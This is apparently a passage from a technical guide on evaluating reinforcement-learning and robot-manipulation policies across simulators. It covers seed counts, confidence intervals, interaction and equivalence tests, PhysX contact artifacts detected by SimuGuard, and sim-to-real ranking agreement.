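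In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured how the number of seeds affects the interval around the mean score, using eight robot tasks in a version of MuJoCo. On average, the interval's half-width was about 90 per cent of the mean score with two seeds, 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five. With ten seeds, it was around 5 per cent on the easiest tasks and 30 per cent on the hardest. On two tasks the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to agree. A narrow interval from three runs is therefore weak evidence that a task is stable.

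A confidence interval for the average narrows towards zero as more runs are added, but the spread between runs does not. A report should give both, because the spread matters to anyone who will train only one policy and install it.

The bootstrap does not assume a bell curve. The researcher draws $n$ scores at random from the $n$ runs, with repeats allowed, averages them, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95 per cent of these averages form the interval. Patterson and colleagues recommend the bootstrap by default, but the t-interval where the distribution allows it, because it needs less data.

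With very few runs the bootstrap fails, because no resampled average can lie outside the range of the observed scores. If the distribution is symmetric, three runs have a 25 per cent chance of all falling on the same side of the true mean. An interval built from them therefore misses the mean at least a quarter of the time, whatever its stated confidence level. In experiments, Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals from three runs were too narrow.

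They also recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarter of scores and averages the rest. For the scores 0, 10, 48, 50, 52, 54, 56 and 90, the plain mean is 45 and the interquartile mean is 51. One unusual game or run can't dominate it, and it needs fewer runs than the median to give a narrow interval. To combine several tasks, researchers pool all the runs before trimming and draw the bootstrap samples separately within each task.

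The trimming can hide failures, however. If 30 of 100 runs fail, the interquartile mean discards 25 of them, and only 5 of the 50 remaining runs are failures. A comparison across simulators should also include the share of failed runs, since a method may fail more often in one simulator than in another. But a few failures are weak evidence of such a difference. If the simulator made no difference to Su and Deng's ten A2C runs and two were bound to collapse, both collapses would occur in the same simulator 44 per cent of the time, so the two in LightSim are very weak evidence against LightSim.

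These intervals reflect how results vary across seeds on the same tasks in the same simulator. More seeds on one set of Atari games would not have shown that the ranking in Castro's comparison of DQN and Rainbow depends on the choice of games. More seeds in CityFlow make the result there more precise but provide no information about results in SUMO.

### Using the same seeds for both methods

A researcher can often narrow the interval for a difference by giving both methods the same seeds and subtracting the scores seed by seed. If the two methods' scores have equal standard deviations and a correlation of $\rho$ across seeds, this pairing multiplies the standard error of the difference by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With a correlation of 0.9, pairing reduces the standard error as much as doing ten times as many runs would.

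Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, tested this in a simulated economy where a learning program sets taxes, with and without the option of a universal basic income. Over 22 shared seeds, the correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. When the program aimed for both growth and equality, the basic income lowered a measure of wealth inequality by 0.039. The paired interval for this reduction was 0.027 to 0.052, but treating the runs as independent gave an interval that included zero.

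Sharma suggests that each seed leads learning towards one of a few tax regimes, and that adding the basic income does not change which one. Runs that share a seed have less in common when they use two different algorithms, or when they use one algorithm in both SUMO and CityFlow, which use random numbers differently. The researcher can still use the same vehicle lists, starting positions and, where the networks have the same shape, starting weights. Giving the learner and the environment separate random generators also helps, because an extra draw by one then does not shift the other's numbers.

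You can check whether pairing worked by computing the correlation between the paired scores. If it is zero, pairing doesn't help, and with only five seeds the paired interval is about 20 per cent wider than the ordinary one because its multiplier is larger. A negative correlation widens the paired interval further.

### Measuring the interaction

The reversal between PressLight and IDQN at the artificial intersection tested by Mei and colleagues shows how to calculate an interaction. With average travel times in seconds, it is

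$$(116.64 - 105.68) - (91.72 - 97.55) = 10.96 + 5.83 = 16.8.$$

The first bracket is PressLight's lead in CityFlow, and the second is its lead in SUMO, which is negative. Because the lead changes sign, the interaction would remain if we compared percentages instead of seconds. When the sign stays the same, an interaction measured in seconds can disappear in percentages. For example, leads of 10 seconds on a 100-second trip and 5 seconds on a 50-second trip differ by 5 seconds, but both are 10 per cent. The researcher should therefore choose the scale before seeing the results.

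To judge whether 16.8 seconds could be luck, we need the variation in all four cells. The published standard deviations are 9.5 seconds for IDQN and 3.3 for PressLight in CityFlow, and 2.5 and 2.0 in SUMO. The variances add up, so with $n$ runs per cell the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{9.474^2 + 3.335^2 + 2.507^2 + 1.960^2}{n}} = \frac{10.5}{\sqrt n}.$$

Mei and colleagues' table does not give the number of runs, or state whether the standard deviations are between runs at all. Some of its columns are probably mislabelled too, since the standard deviation of IDQN's throughput in SUMO is 0.0092 vehicles, which is impossible for a handful of runs that count whole vehicles. If the travel-time figures do describe variation between runs, these are the intervals we would get, using a t-interval that allows for unequal variances:

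| Runs per cell | Standard error (s) | 95% interval for the interaction (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.1 | −2.6 to 36.2 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 5.3 to 28.3 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 9.6 to 24.0 |

Five runs per cell would be enough to establish an interaction, but three would not. Many papers multiply the standard error by 1.96 regardless of sample size. With three runs, that would give an interval of 4.9 to 28.7 seconds, which excludes zero and would wrongly suggest that three runs are enough.

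It is easier to show that the gap between two algorithms depends on the simulator (an interaction) than to show that their ranking reverses, which requires a different algorithm to have a clear lead in each simulator. With five runs per cell, IDQN's lead in SUMO would be 5.8 ± 3.3 seconds, and PressLight's lead in CityFlow would be 11.0 ± 11.6 seconds. We could then conclude that there is an interaction, but not quite that the ranking reverses, because the range for PressLight's lead includes zero.

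Four fifths of the variance comes from IDQN in CityFlow. Five extra runs in that cell alone would narrow the interval from ± 11.5 seconds to ± 7.7. Doubling the runs in all four cells would take 20 extra runs and narrow it to ± 7.2.

The reference controllers' results suggest that the simulators cause at least part of the interaction. At the same intersection, SOTL is 92 seconds faster than MaxPressure in CityFlow and 17 seconds slower in SUMO. Neither controller learns, so training seeds cannot explain this 108-second interaction. Mei and colleagues checked their calibration on three other networks, so the simulators may be poorly matched on this one. If so, the result for PressLight and IDQN is specific to this pair of environments and may disappear after better calibration.

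### How many runs to plan

The number of runs follows from the smallest difference that matters. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which deals with reinforcement learning for language models, uses the standard formula

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

for the runs per method, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\Delta$ the true difference. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, $z_\alpha + z_\beta$ is 2.8. With a standard deviation of 5 points, a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per method, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes 99.

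An interaction involves four cells, so detecting one takes twice as many runs per cell as detecting a difference of the same size between two cells. If the standard deviations are unequal, the sum of the four variances replaces $2\sigma^2$ in the formula. Detecting an interaction of 5 seconds at the artificial intersection would take about 35 runs per cell, or 140 in total. At the training times that Mei and colleagues measured, with SUMO running through its fast interface, these would take about 114 hours if run one after another.

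A researcher who doesn't know the standard deviations can estimate them from a pilot. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* suggests about ten seeds. For paired runs, the researcher needs the standard deviation of the differences.

The calculation applies to one comparison chosen in advance. Nine controllers make 36 pairs, and someone who searches all of them for the most striking reversal will probably find one by chance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends correcting the intervals when there are many comparisons, for example by the Bonferroni method, which for 36 comparisons lowers the error rate for each from 5 per cent to 0.14 per cent.

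### Rank correlation at the Cologne intersection

For more than two methods, researchers often summarise the agreement between simulators with Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_i$ is the difference between method $i$'s ranks in the two simulators and there are $k$ methods, then

$$\rho_S = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{k(k^2-1)}.$$

These are Mei and colleagues' travel times for nine controllers at the single Cologne intersection:

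| Controller | CityFlow (s) | Rank | SUMO (s) | Rank | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPG | 46.7 | 1 | 1,105.6 | 8 | 49 |
| IDQN | 50.6 | 2 | 50.0 | 1 | 1 |
| PressLight | 51.8 | 3 | 54.5 | 2 | 1 |
| IPPO | 55.7 | 4 | 1,134.2 | 9 | 25 |
| MaxPressure | 58.3 | 5 | 56.9 | 3 | 4 |
| FRAP | 66.7 | 6 | 93.4 | 4 | 4 |
| Fixed timing, 30 s | 157.0 | 7 | 109.2 | 5 | 4 |
| Fixed timing, 10 s | 206.5 | 8 | 257.4 | 6 | 4 |
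| SOTL | 1,358.6 | 9 | 278.0 | 7 | 4 |

The squared rank differences add up to 96, so the correlation is $1 - 576/720 = 0.2$. MAPG and IPPO had learned almost nothing in SUMO when training stopped. The other seven controllers rank in the same order in both simulators, so the correlation without those two is 1.0.

The rank correlation of 0.2 correctly summarizes the published ranking at that training length. It doesn't show that SUMO and CityFlow disagree about signal control in general, because all 12 pairs of controllers that change order involve MAPG or IPPO. The correlation of 1.0 comes from seven controllers that either do not learn or had learned the task in both simulators. Seven controllers would fall into the same order by chance only once in 5,040 times, but several of these pairs are easy to rank, since a learned policy that works should beat fixed timing in any simulator.

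Dropping two methods after seeing the results also lets a researcher choose the answer. Setting an exclusion rule beforehand avoids this. For example, a rule that excludes any learned method that ends up slower than the better fixed timing in either simulator would have removed exactly MAPG and IPPO here. Training those two methods for longer would be better than excluding them.

The rank correlation of 1.0 is less certain than it looks, because IDQN beats PressLight by only 1.2 seconds in CityFlow, where the published standard deviations are 2.1 and 2.3. If these describe variation between runs, one new run of each would put PressLight ahead about 35 per cent of the time. The correlation would then fall only to 0.96, even though the best method, which is usually what the reader wants to know, would have changed. Rank correlation also ignores the size of the differences, so SOTL can rank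 last of the seven in both simulators with 1,359 seconds in one and 278 in the other. A paper should therefore print the full table next to the correlation and give an interval for the correlation, calculated by resampling the runs.

### Testing for agreement

Finding no significant difference between simulators does not show that they agree, though researchers sometimes draw that conclusion. Agarwal and colleagues warn against it because a study with few runs can miss a large effect. With two very noisy runs per cell, a test would find no significant difference between almost any two simulators.

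An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the interaction is large enough to matter and requires evidence that it is not. Before the runs, the researcher fixes a margin $\delta$, the largest interaction that would not matter in practice. The simulators count as equivalent for this comparison only if the data rule out interactions below $-\delta$ and above $+\delta$. At the 5 per cent level, the 90 per cent confidence interval for the interaction must lie entirely between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$. The interval is 90 per cent because each bound is tested separately at the 5 per cent level.

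IDQN and PressLight at the Cologne intersection make a good example. IDQN's lead is 1.2 seconds in CityFlow and 4.6 in SUMO, which is an interaction of 3.4 seconds. With the published standard deviations, again treated as variation between runs, the tests would come out as follows:

| Runs per cell | 95% interval (s) | Significantly different from zero? | 90% interval (s) | Equivalent within 5 s? | Equivalent within 10 s? |
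|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.6 to 8.3 | no | −0.5 to 7.2 | no | yes |
| 5 | 0.1 to 6.6 | yes | 0.7 to 6.0 | no | yes |

With three runs per cell and a 5-second margin, there are too few runs to show either a difference or agreement. With five runs and a 10-second margin, the interaction is real but too small to matter. A test for a difference alone cannot distinguish these two cases.

The margin must be based on the decision that the comparison will inform. A city that would replace its controllers only for a gain of 10 seconds per trip can tolerate a larger interaction than a researcher who claims a 3-second improvement. A researcher who sets the margin after seeing the interval can always choose a margin wide enough to pass.

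### PhySA

Fu, He and colleagues (2026) show in *PhySA* how easily the effect of a training run can look like the effect of a simulator. Their method, also called PhySA, designs rewards to make a humanoid robot walk more smoothly. They compared it with an earlier method, Prompt2Policy, using average joint acceleration to measure smoothness.

| Simulator and set-up | Seeds | Reduction in joint acceleration (%) | p-value |
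|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo, main run | 1 | 59.5 | – |
| MuJoCo, repeated from scratch | 3 | 7.2 | 0.45 |
| Isaac Lab | 3 | 2.2 | 0.71 |
| Isaac Lab, smoothness reward × 50 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.91 |

Fu and colleagues' main run in MuJoCo shows a gain of 57 per cent, but 52 of those points disappear when they repeat the experiment in the same simulator with three seeds. Some of that drop may come from the training procedure instead of the seed, because the main run continued from saved policies while the repeats started from scratch. Someone who compared only the main run with Isaac Lab would wrongly attribute the whole loss to the change of simulator.

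PhySA's gain over Prompt2Policy was 7.2 per cent in MuJoCo and 2.2 per cent in Isaac Lab. This is the fair comparison, but three seeds are far too few to separate the two figures. If the p-values come from the paired t-tests that Fu and colleagues describe, the 95 per cent intervals are roughly ± 33 points in MuJoCo and ± 22 in Isaac Lab. The Isaac Lab result is therefore compatible with no gain and with a gain of 20 per cent. The paper's statement that the gain does not carry over to other simulators is too strong, because the replication established neither a gain in MuJoCo nor the absence of one in Isaac Lab. PhySA did reduce joint acceleration by 26 to 32 per cent compared with three other methods in MuJoCo, with three seeds each, although its episodes were shorter.

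Fu and colleagues attribute much of the gap between simulators to the physics time step. When they retrained in MuJoCo with a coarser step, joint acceleration rose almost fivefold. The metric therefore depends on the time step, but PhySA's advantage would shrink only if the baseline's joint acceleration rose by a smaller factor.

In another test of 38 settings, on a different humanoid, the Unitree G1, the best setting reduced joint acceleration by 4.8 per cent (p = 0.04). If none of the 38 settings had a real effect, about two would still reach p < 0.05 by chance, so this result was rightly not counted as a success.

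The three-seed results are enough for a rough plan. Detecting a 7.2 per cent gain over Prompt2Policy in MuJoCo would take about 28 paired seeds. Showing that the gain falls from 7.2 per cent in MuJoCo to 2.2 per cent in Isaac Lab would take about 80 paired seeds in each simulator.

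## Finding the failures that the simulator caused

Running more seeds and episodes does not remove failures that the physics engine causes. If PhysX throws the can out of the basket in one episode in ten, the policy's measured success rate will be too low. In a comparison with MuJoCo, the lower rate would look like an interaction between policy and simulator. To interpret the gap, the researcher has to find out whether the policy or the engine caused each failure.

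Most audits of robot benchmarks don't check whether the simulator caused a failure. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, tested five benchmarks for shortcuts, statistically insignificant gains, overfitting and dependence on the source of the training data. RoboTwin 2.0 failed fewer of these tests than LIBERO and CALVIN, but none of the tests can detect failures caused by the physics engine, such as when it throws a can.

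Zhou and colleagues built SimuGuard, a plugin that runs inside a benchmark's own evaluation script, to find failures that the simulator caused. They used it mainly on RoboTwin with two policies. LingBot-VA predicts future video together with its actions, while HyVLA goes from camera images and a written instruction to actions. Contact artifacts were concentrated in five tasks where the robot puts an object into a thin-walled basket or bowl. On those tasks, 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures contained an artifact, compared with 12 of its 146 failures on the other 45 tasks. An artifact in a failed episode may not have caused the failure, so SimuGuard also replays the episode without the artifact.

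### From a failed episode to its cause

The can's speed jumps within a single 4-millisecond physics step, between two camera frames, so the video shows the can flying but not what launched it. SimuGuard therefore records the joint commands before every physics step, and the position, velocity and contacts of every body after it. Recording takes 7.5 to 11.6 ms of computing time per step in RoboTwin. It must not change the episode, and all 59 object trajectories that Zhou and colleagues compared were identical with the recorder on and off.

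The detector then searches for motion that starts at a contact. It selects an object that touched something in the last 40 ms, moves faster than 0.5 m/s, and changed velocity by at least 0.35 m/s within one step. Gravity alone adds only 0.04 m/s per step. The object must also travel at least 4 cm and either fly free or keep colliding violently with its container.

Two filters remove false alarms. A dropped bottle can move fast after it hits a bin, so the first filter compares the object's peak speed with the speed it would reach by falling. After a drop of 20 cm that speed is 2 m/s, and the detector keeps the event only if the object exceeds 3 m/s. In a task where the robot throws bottles away, this filter removed all 20 false alarms. The second filter discards events in which a moving body carried the object along, such as bread in a basket that the robot pushes across the floor.

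SimuGuard then replays the episode by rebuilding the scene from its seed and applying the recorded joint commands from the first step, which reproduces the episode to the last bit. Loading a saved state from the middle of the episode would be quicker, but the trajectories drift apart by millimetres to centimetres because the saved state leaves out hidden information that PhysX keeps about existing contacts. The replay also needs to restore the gripper opening that the policy commanded, because RoboTwin's success checks read it. When Zhou and colleagues did not restore that value, only 7 of 12 replays ended with the recorded verdict. *Faster and Better?* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in RoboCasa, where reloading a successful final state can produce a failure because the checker still uses the target positions of another scene.

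An exact replay makes a controlled experiment possible. Zhou and colleagues changed one simulation parameter 0.1 seconds before the first artifact and left everything earlier identical to the recording. When they changed a parameter from the first step instead, failures that contained no artifact also turned into successes, so those reruns could not isolate the cause. With the late switch, they reran LingBot-VA's 21 failures with an artifact on the can task, and also its 16 successes with one, which the speeds below include:

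| Change 0.1 s before the artifact | Failures that now pass, of 21 | Median peak speed of the can (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Separation speed capped at 1 m/s | 18 | 1.39 |
| Can ten times heavier | 14 | 3.72 |
| More solver iterations | 12 | 11.20 |

A pass alone is weak evidence that a change removed the fault, because a thrown can sometimes lands back in the basket. Only the cap also kept the can slow. NVIDIA's *Best Practices Guide* for PhysX recommends the same cap for objects that start out overlapping, and adds that more velocity iterations may help. Zhou and colleagues raised position and velocity iterations together, so their result does not show whether raising velocity iterations alone would help.

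### An overlap that did not exist

Just before the ejection in the original episode, the can was drifting at 0.2 m/s, and the nearest relevant pieces of the can and basket wall were 21 mm apart. One step later, PhysX computed a 27.5 mm overlap between them, and the can left at 22 m/s. Across the 99 artifacts on this task, the median overlap was 21.5 mm, although the can moved less than a millimetre in the step that produced it.

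The fault comes from the rounding limit described earlier, below which PhysX treats a triangle as having no area. PhysX finds the nearest points of two convex shapes with the GJK algorithm, which closes in on them through a series of triangles. In PhysX 5.3.1, the version in RoboTwin, the limit is high enough to reject a right triangle with short sides of 1.8 cm. The search then stops early and returns points that are not the nearest ones. The next routine uses these points to select a face on the wrong side of the thin piece, adds the gap to the piece's thickness, and treats the sum as the depth of an overlap. The solver removes this false overlap within one step.

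PhysX 5.4.0 lowered the limit from $2^{-23}$ to $2^{-46}$, which reduced the short sides of the smallest acceptable right triangle with equal short sides from 18.6 mm to about 0.35 mm. Zhou and colleagues ran PhysX's contact code outside the simulator on the recorded positions of 20 false contacts and 4 real ones. The old limit produced all 24 contacts, while the new limit removed the 20 false ones and left the depths of the 4 real ones unchanged. They then changed only this constant in RoboTwin's engine. Over 60 seeds of each task, the number of episodes in which RoboTwin's scripted demonstration had an artifact fell from 18 to 1 on the can task and from 6 to 0 on a task with three bowls.

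In the earlier stress test, PhysX threw the can from most positions and MuJoCo from few. Almost all the runs started from real overlaps, so the test measures how violently each engine reacts to an overlap, not how often it computes a false one. PhysX reacted violently only to deep overlaps. The can's median exit speed was 0.13 m/s for overlaps below 10 mm and 9.4 m/s for those above. A third engine, Bullet, pushed the can out of a 20 mm overlap at about 1 m/s by default, close to MuJoCo, and at 10 m/s with stronger error correction.

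Lowering the limit cannot help when the overlap is real. In another test, a heavy cube lands on a light one and sinks 32 mm into it, and PhysX shoots the light cube out at 63 m/s with either limit.

### The scripted expert as a control

A failed policy might have released the can at a bad angle or misjudged the basket's position. RoboTwin also has a scripted expert, a program that reads every object's exact position from the simulator and follows a planned motion, with no camera or training. If the physics engine throws the can for the expert too, poor perception or poor learning cannot explain the failure.

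RoboTwin runs the expert first on each seed and scores a policy only if the expert passes. On the can task, this rule skipped 22 seeds over three rounds of 30 scored episodes. The expert's failure contained an artifact in 16 of the 22, and 13 of those 16 passed when Zhou and colleagues replayed them with the cap. The engine fault had thus removed scenes from the test before any policy acted. The remaining scenes are probably less prone to artifacts, so the scores may understate how often the fault occurs.

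An expert can also fail because it finds no workable plan. Over 60 seeds of the three-bowl task, this happened on 25 seeds in the released engine and 24 in the repaired one. When the expert had a valid plan, it always succeeded in the repaired engine but failed 5 times in the released one. Only those 5 failures may have been caused by the engine.

The expert's result on a seed can change from one run to the next, so two policies may face different scenes. For this reason, *HOG-WAM* (2026), which compares robot policies on RoboTwin, treats the starting scenes as unpaired. To compare policies seed by seed, as the previous section recommends, a researcher has to use only the seeds that every policy received, or give every policy the same fixed list of seeds.

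### Four ways to correct the score

Let $N$ be the number of scored episodes, $S$ the number of successes, $A$ the set of episodes with an artifact, and $S_A$ the number of successes in $A$. If only the episodes in $A$ could have ended differently, the success rate in an engine that never ejects objects lies between

$$\frac{S-S_A}{N} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{S-S_A+|A|}{N}.$$

The lower bound assumes that every episode in $A$ would fail, and the upper bound assumes that every one would succeed. On the five container tasks, LingBot-VA has $N=260$, $S=216$, $|A|=59$ and $S_A=19$, so its range is 75.8 to 98.5 per cent. HyVLA's range is 86.0 to 96.0 per cent. The ranges overlap, so the two cannot be ranked from the bounds alone.

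A replay gives a single number. Write $y_e$ for the recorded outcome of episode $e$ (1 for success, 0 for failure) and $r_e$ for its outcome when SimuGuard replays the same actions with the cap. Then

$$\hat s = \frac{1}{N}\Big(S + \sum_{e\in A}(r_e-y_e)\Big).$$

For this score, the cap acts only on the ejected object, from 0.1 seconds before the artifact to 0.2 seconds after it. Of LingBot-VA's 40 failures with an artifact, 21 passed, and of its 19 successes, 10 failed. The corrected score is $(216+21-10)/260$, or 87.3 per cent. The four scores rest on different assumptions:

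| Score | Assumption | LingBot-VA (%) | HyVLA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | every ejection is the policy's fault | 83.1 | 90.0 |
| Replay with the short cap | the policy would have chosen the same actions without the ejection | 87.3 | 91.0 |
| Exclusion: drop episodes with an artifact | they were as hard as the rest | 98.0 | 95.6 |
| New episodes with the cap always on | the cap changes nothing that the task needs | 87.1 | 78.4 |

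HyVLA leads by 7 points in the reported scores and by 4 after the replay, but LingBot-VA leads by 2 under exclusion and by 9 when the cap stays on. Part of HyVLA's lead comes from the mix of tasks. The can task makes up 90 of LingBot-VA's 260 episodes but 20 of HyVLA's 100. If all five tasks count equally, LingBot-VA's reported score rises to 85.6 per cent and its replay score to 89.2, and HyVLA's lead after the replay falls below 2 points.

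The permanent cap is the least convincing correction. On a task where the robot places an object in a basket, the cap cut LingBot-VA's success rate from 90 to 50 per cent, although only 2 of 20 episodes had contained an artifact. The cap probably also weakens ordinary contacts, such as the fingers' grip on an object.

To check that the short cap does not rescue failures by itself, Zhou and colleagues applied it to 133 episodes without an artifact, at the gripper's first touch of an object. No outcome changed. This is good evidence that the cap doesn't spoil successes, since 123 of the episodes were successes. The evidence about rescues is weaker because only 10 episodes were failures, and a cap that rescues a quarter of failures on average could still rescue none of 10.

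### Scores in the repaired engine

Repairing the engine makes these corrections unnecessary. In the repaired engine, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes on the five tasks, up from 89 in the released engine, and HyVLA succeeded in 94, up from 90. Episodes with an artifact fell from 12 to 0 for LingBot-VA and from 10 to 1 for HyVLA. On 39 other tasks, LingBot-VA succeeded in 719 of 780 episodes, almost the same as the 721 in the released engine.

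The four-point gap between the policies is within sampling noise. Zhou and colleagues ran HyVLA for 200 more episodes in the repaired engine, and it succeeded in 196, or 98 per cent. Exclusion came closest to these results, and the replay underestimated LingBot-VA's success rate. Exclusion worked well here because both policies rarely failed without an artifact, so the remaining episodes were almost all successes. It may not work as well elsewhere.

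Zhou and colleagues also compared five models on a real two-armed robot. They fine-tuned each model on 100 real demonstrations per task and tested it ten times on each of three tasks.

| Model | Released engine, of 100 | Repaired engine, of 100 | Real robot, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 89 | 98 | 24 |
| InternVLA-A1 | 86 | 98 | 23 |
| LingBot-VLA | 82 | 95 | 21 |
| HyVLA | 90 | 94 | 20 |
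| StarVLA | 60 | 71 | 10 |

The rank correlation with the real robot is 0.40 for the released engine and 0.97 for the repaired one, but the improvement is less certain than it looks. Including HyVLA's extra episodes brings its repaired score to 290 of 300, or 96.7 per cent, which puts it ahead of LingBot-VLA and lowers the correlation to about 0.88. On the robot, the top four models are within four successes of each other in 30 attempts, so a repeat could easily reorder them. Only StarVLA's last place is clear, and the released engine also ranked it last. The models also use different weights in simulation and on the robot, so the comparison tests whether the ranking of models carries over, not the ranking of fixed policies.

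### Other benchmarks

On other benchmarks, removing episodes with artifacts usually changed the score by a point or less:

| Benchmark (engine) | Policy | Reported (%) | Corrected (%) | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin, all 50 tasks (PhysX) | LingBot-VA | 90.8 | 93.0 | 2,060 |
| RoboLab (PhysX) | π0.5 | 28.1 | 28.5 | 2,400 |
| RoboLab (PhysX) | GR00T N1.7 | 8.8 | 9.1 | 2,400 |
| RoboDojo (PhysX) | XR-1 | 40.0 | 48.5 | 40 |
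| LIBERO (MuJoCo) | π0.5 | 95.2 | 95.5 | 400 |
| RoboCasa (MuJoCo) | XR-1 | 61.7 | 62.7 | 300 |

The one large change comes from 40 episodes, seven of which had an artifact. For eight other models on RoboDojo, which has matching simulated and real tasks, correcting for artifacts changed scores by −0.1 to +0.9 points. The models' ranking did not change, so its rank correlation with real success rates stayed at 0.81. An artifact lowers the score only if the policy would otherwise have succeeded, which is uncommon for a policy that fails 80 or 90 per cent of the time.

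The RoboLab and RoboDojo corrections depend on human review, because only 26 per cent of the episodes the detector flagged on RoboLab, and 30 per cent on RoboDojo, contained a real artifact. On RoboTwin's can task, by contrast, five robotics engineers judged 37 of 40 detected events physically implausible. Many of the false alarms on RoboLab came from a shelf rack sliding across the table. A reviewer who watched 200 unflagged episodes found only 1 that the detector had missed. Contact depth helps to separate real alarms from false ones. On RoboDojo, 24 of 38 checked alarms with a deep contact were real, compared with 8 of 62 with a contact shallower than 3 mm.

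RoboDojo's false contacts resemble RoboTwin's but have a different cause, because RoboDojo runs PhysX contact detection on the GPU, where the triangle limit does not apply. Zhou and colleagues restarted one episode just before an ejection. PhysX computed a contact 13 mm deep between a tube and a rack on the GPU, but no contact on the CPU. They have not found the cause. MuJoCo can also produce false contacts. In one LIBERO episode, it computed an overlap of 243 mm between a mug and a microwave plate that were 1.4 mm apart by its own distance function. The mug left the soft contact at 1.6 m/s, and the episode failed.

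SimuGuard also found errors that begin before the policy acts. Of LIBERO's 2,000 stored starting states, 650 place objects inside the floor or table, up to 38 mm deep, and MuJoCo pushes them out at up to 1.8 m/s. The objects come to rest before the policy's first action. π0.5 succeeded in 96.2 per cent of 130 episodes that started this way and in 94.8 per cent of the other 270, so the error had no visible effect on the score. On RoboLab, some objects stuck to a fully open gripper. A simple rule flagged 179 of 4,800 episodes for this, and the researchers confirmed about half of the 20 they checked.

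### Failures that no contact explains

The success check can be wrong even when the policy acts correctly and the engine behaves normally. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* reports 61 defects in the success checks of RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo. Forty gave credit for incomplete tasks and 21 rejected completed ones. In one RoboTwin task, a robot scores a success while it still holds a mouse 21 cm above the stand, because the check reads the command to open the gripper instead of the position of the fingers. Most of these checks would pass a test with the scripted expert, which completes each task in only one way.

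Correcting the checks lowered LingBot-VA's score on RoboTwin from 93.1 to 90.0 per cent, while removing artifact episodes had raised it by about 2 points in Zhou and colleagues' runs. The two errors partly cancel, so correcting only one could make the score less accurate. The corrected checks did not change the ranking of policies on any of the three benchmarks, but X-VLA's score on a bell-ringing task fell from 95 to 20 per cent because its gripper stopped above the bell.

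Wrong object properties are harder to detect because nothing moves in an impossible way. Chen and colleagues found that RoboTwin gives the default mass of 10 grams to more than 60 per cent of the movable objects they audited, and 1 gram to a hammer that should weigh 600. They compared a policy with a faster approximation of itself on a task with a small fan. The faster version scored higher with the default mass, at 61 per cent to 40, but the original scored higher with a realistic mass, at 38 per cent to 33. Training the original with the realistic mass raised its score to 53 per cent, so some of the drop came from testing it on objects heavier than those it had trained with.

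### What a replay of recorded actions cannot show

A replay shows what the recorded actions would have done in slightly different physics. Without the ejection, the real policy would have seen the can lying in the basket and might have acted differently from then on. To test this, Zhou and colleagues let LingBot-VA take over one second before the artifact in each of the 21 can failures. With unchanged physics, 10 episodes passed, because the policy samples its actions at random and often avoided the artifact on a second attempt. With the object's speed limited to 2 m/s, 15 passed, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.18). A replay can therefore establish that the engine determined the outcome of a particular episode, but the same scene might have ended well with the fault still present.

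Replaying recorded episodes also cannot measure a policy's success rate in a repaired engine. The lower triangle limit changes ordinary contacts during the grasp as well, so the motion drifts away from the recording long before the can reaches the basket. When Zhou and colleagues replayed all 260 container episodes in the repaired engine, 34 of the 40 failures with an artifact succeeded, but 27 of the 197 successes without one failed. A replay cannot correct the grip as the policy would have, so only new episodes can test the repair fairly.

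### A procedure for benchmark owners

Zhou and colleagues recommend that benchmarks record every physics step, publish the number of episodes with an artifact along with the score without them, and repair the engine if artifacts are frequent. Their experiments suggest the following order of work:

1. Run the scripted expert on every seed with the recorder on, before testing any policy. Publish the skipped seeds and the reason for each, and restore scenes that only an engine fault removed.
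2. Record every physics step of the policies' episodes, with the seed, the engine version and any value that the success check reads. Confirm that a replay without changes matches the recording.
3. Have people watch the flagged clips, mixed with unflagged ones, without knowing which policy or rule produced them.
4. Replay the confirmed episodes with one setting changed just before the artifact. Apply the same change to failures and successes without an artifact as a control.
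5. Publish the reported score, the bounds and the number of artifacts for each policy and task. If the bounds of two policies overlap, do not rank them on these episodes.
6. If one fault recurs, repair it in the engine and run new episodes for every policy, including on tasks that had no artifacts. The repair may change the way the robot grips things there too.

A reader who has only the published paper can check the engine version. SAPIEN, the simulator that RoboTwin runs on, still contained PhysX 5.3.1 in releases 3.0.0 and 3.0.3. A low RoboTwin score with either release on a task with thin-walled containers is weak evidence against a policy until someone has looked at the failures.

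## Deciding which simulator to believe when they disagree

Sometimes PressLight still beats IDQN in CityFlow and loses to it in SUMO even though the tasks match, the calibration is tight, there are plenty of seeds, and nobody has found an engine fault. A majority vote with a third simulator can't settle this, because simulators share assumptions. CityFlow and SUMO both use car-following models derived from Krauß's, so they could agree and both be wrong about real drivers in the same way. The simulator to believe is the one that ranks policies in the same order as the real system does.

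### Robots that slid along walls

Habitat simulates a robot navigating buildings, and a 2019 research competition used it to rank navigation policies. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) ran nine policies both in Habitat and on LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, and correlated the two sets of scores. With the competition's settings, the correlation was 0.60 for a score that rewards short routes and 0.18 for the success rate. Nine of the 36 possible pairs of policies ranked in one order in simulation and the opposite order in reality.

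One problem was that Habitat let a robot slide along a wall after hitting it. Policies trained at large scale learned to use this as a shortcut, but the real robot stops when it touches a wall. *Out of the Box* (2021) describes the same failure in other buildings, where robots got stuck trying to slide. A second simulator with the same collision rule would have agreed with Habitat.

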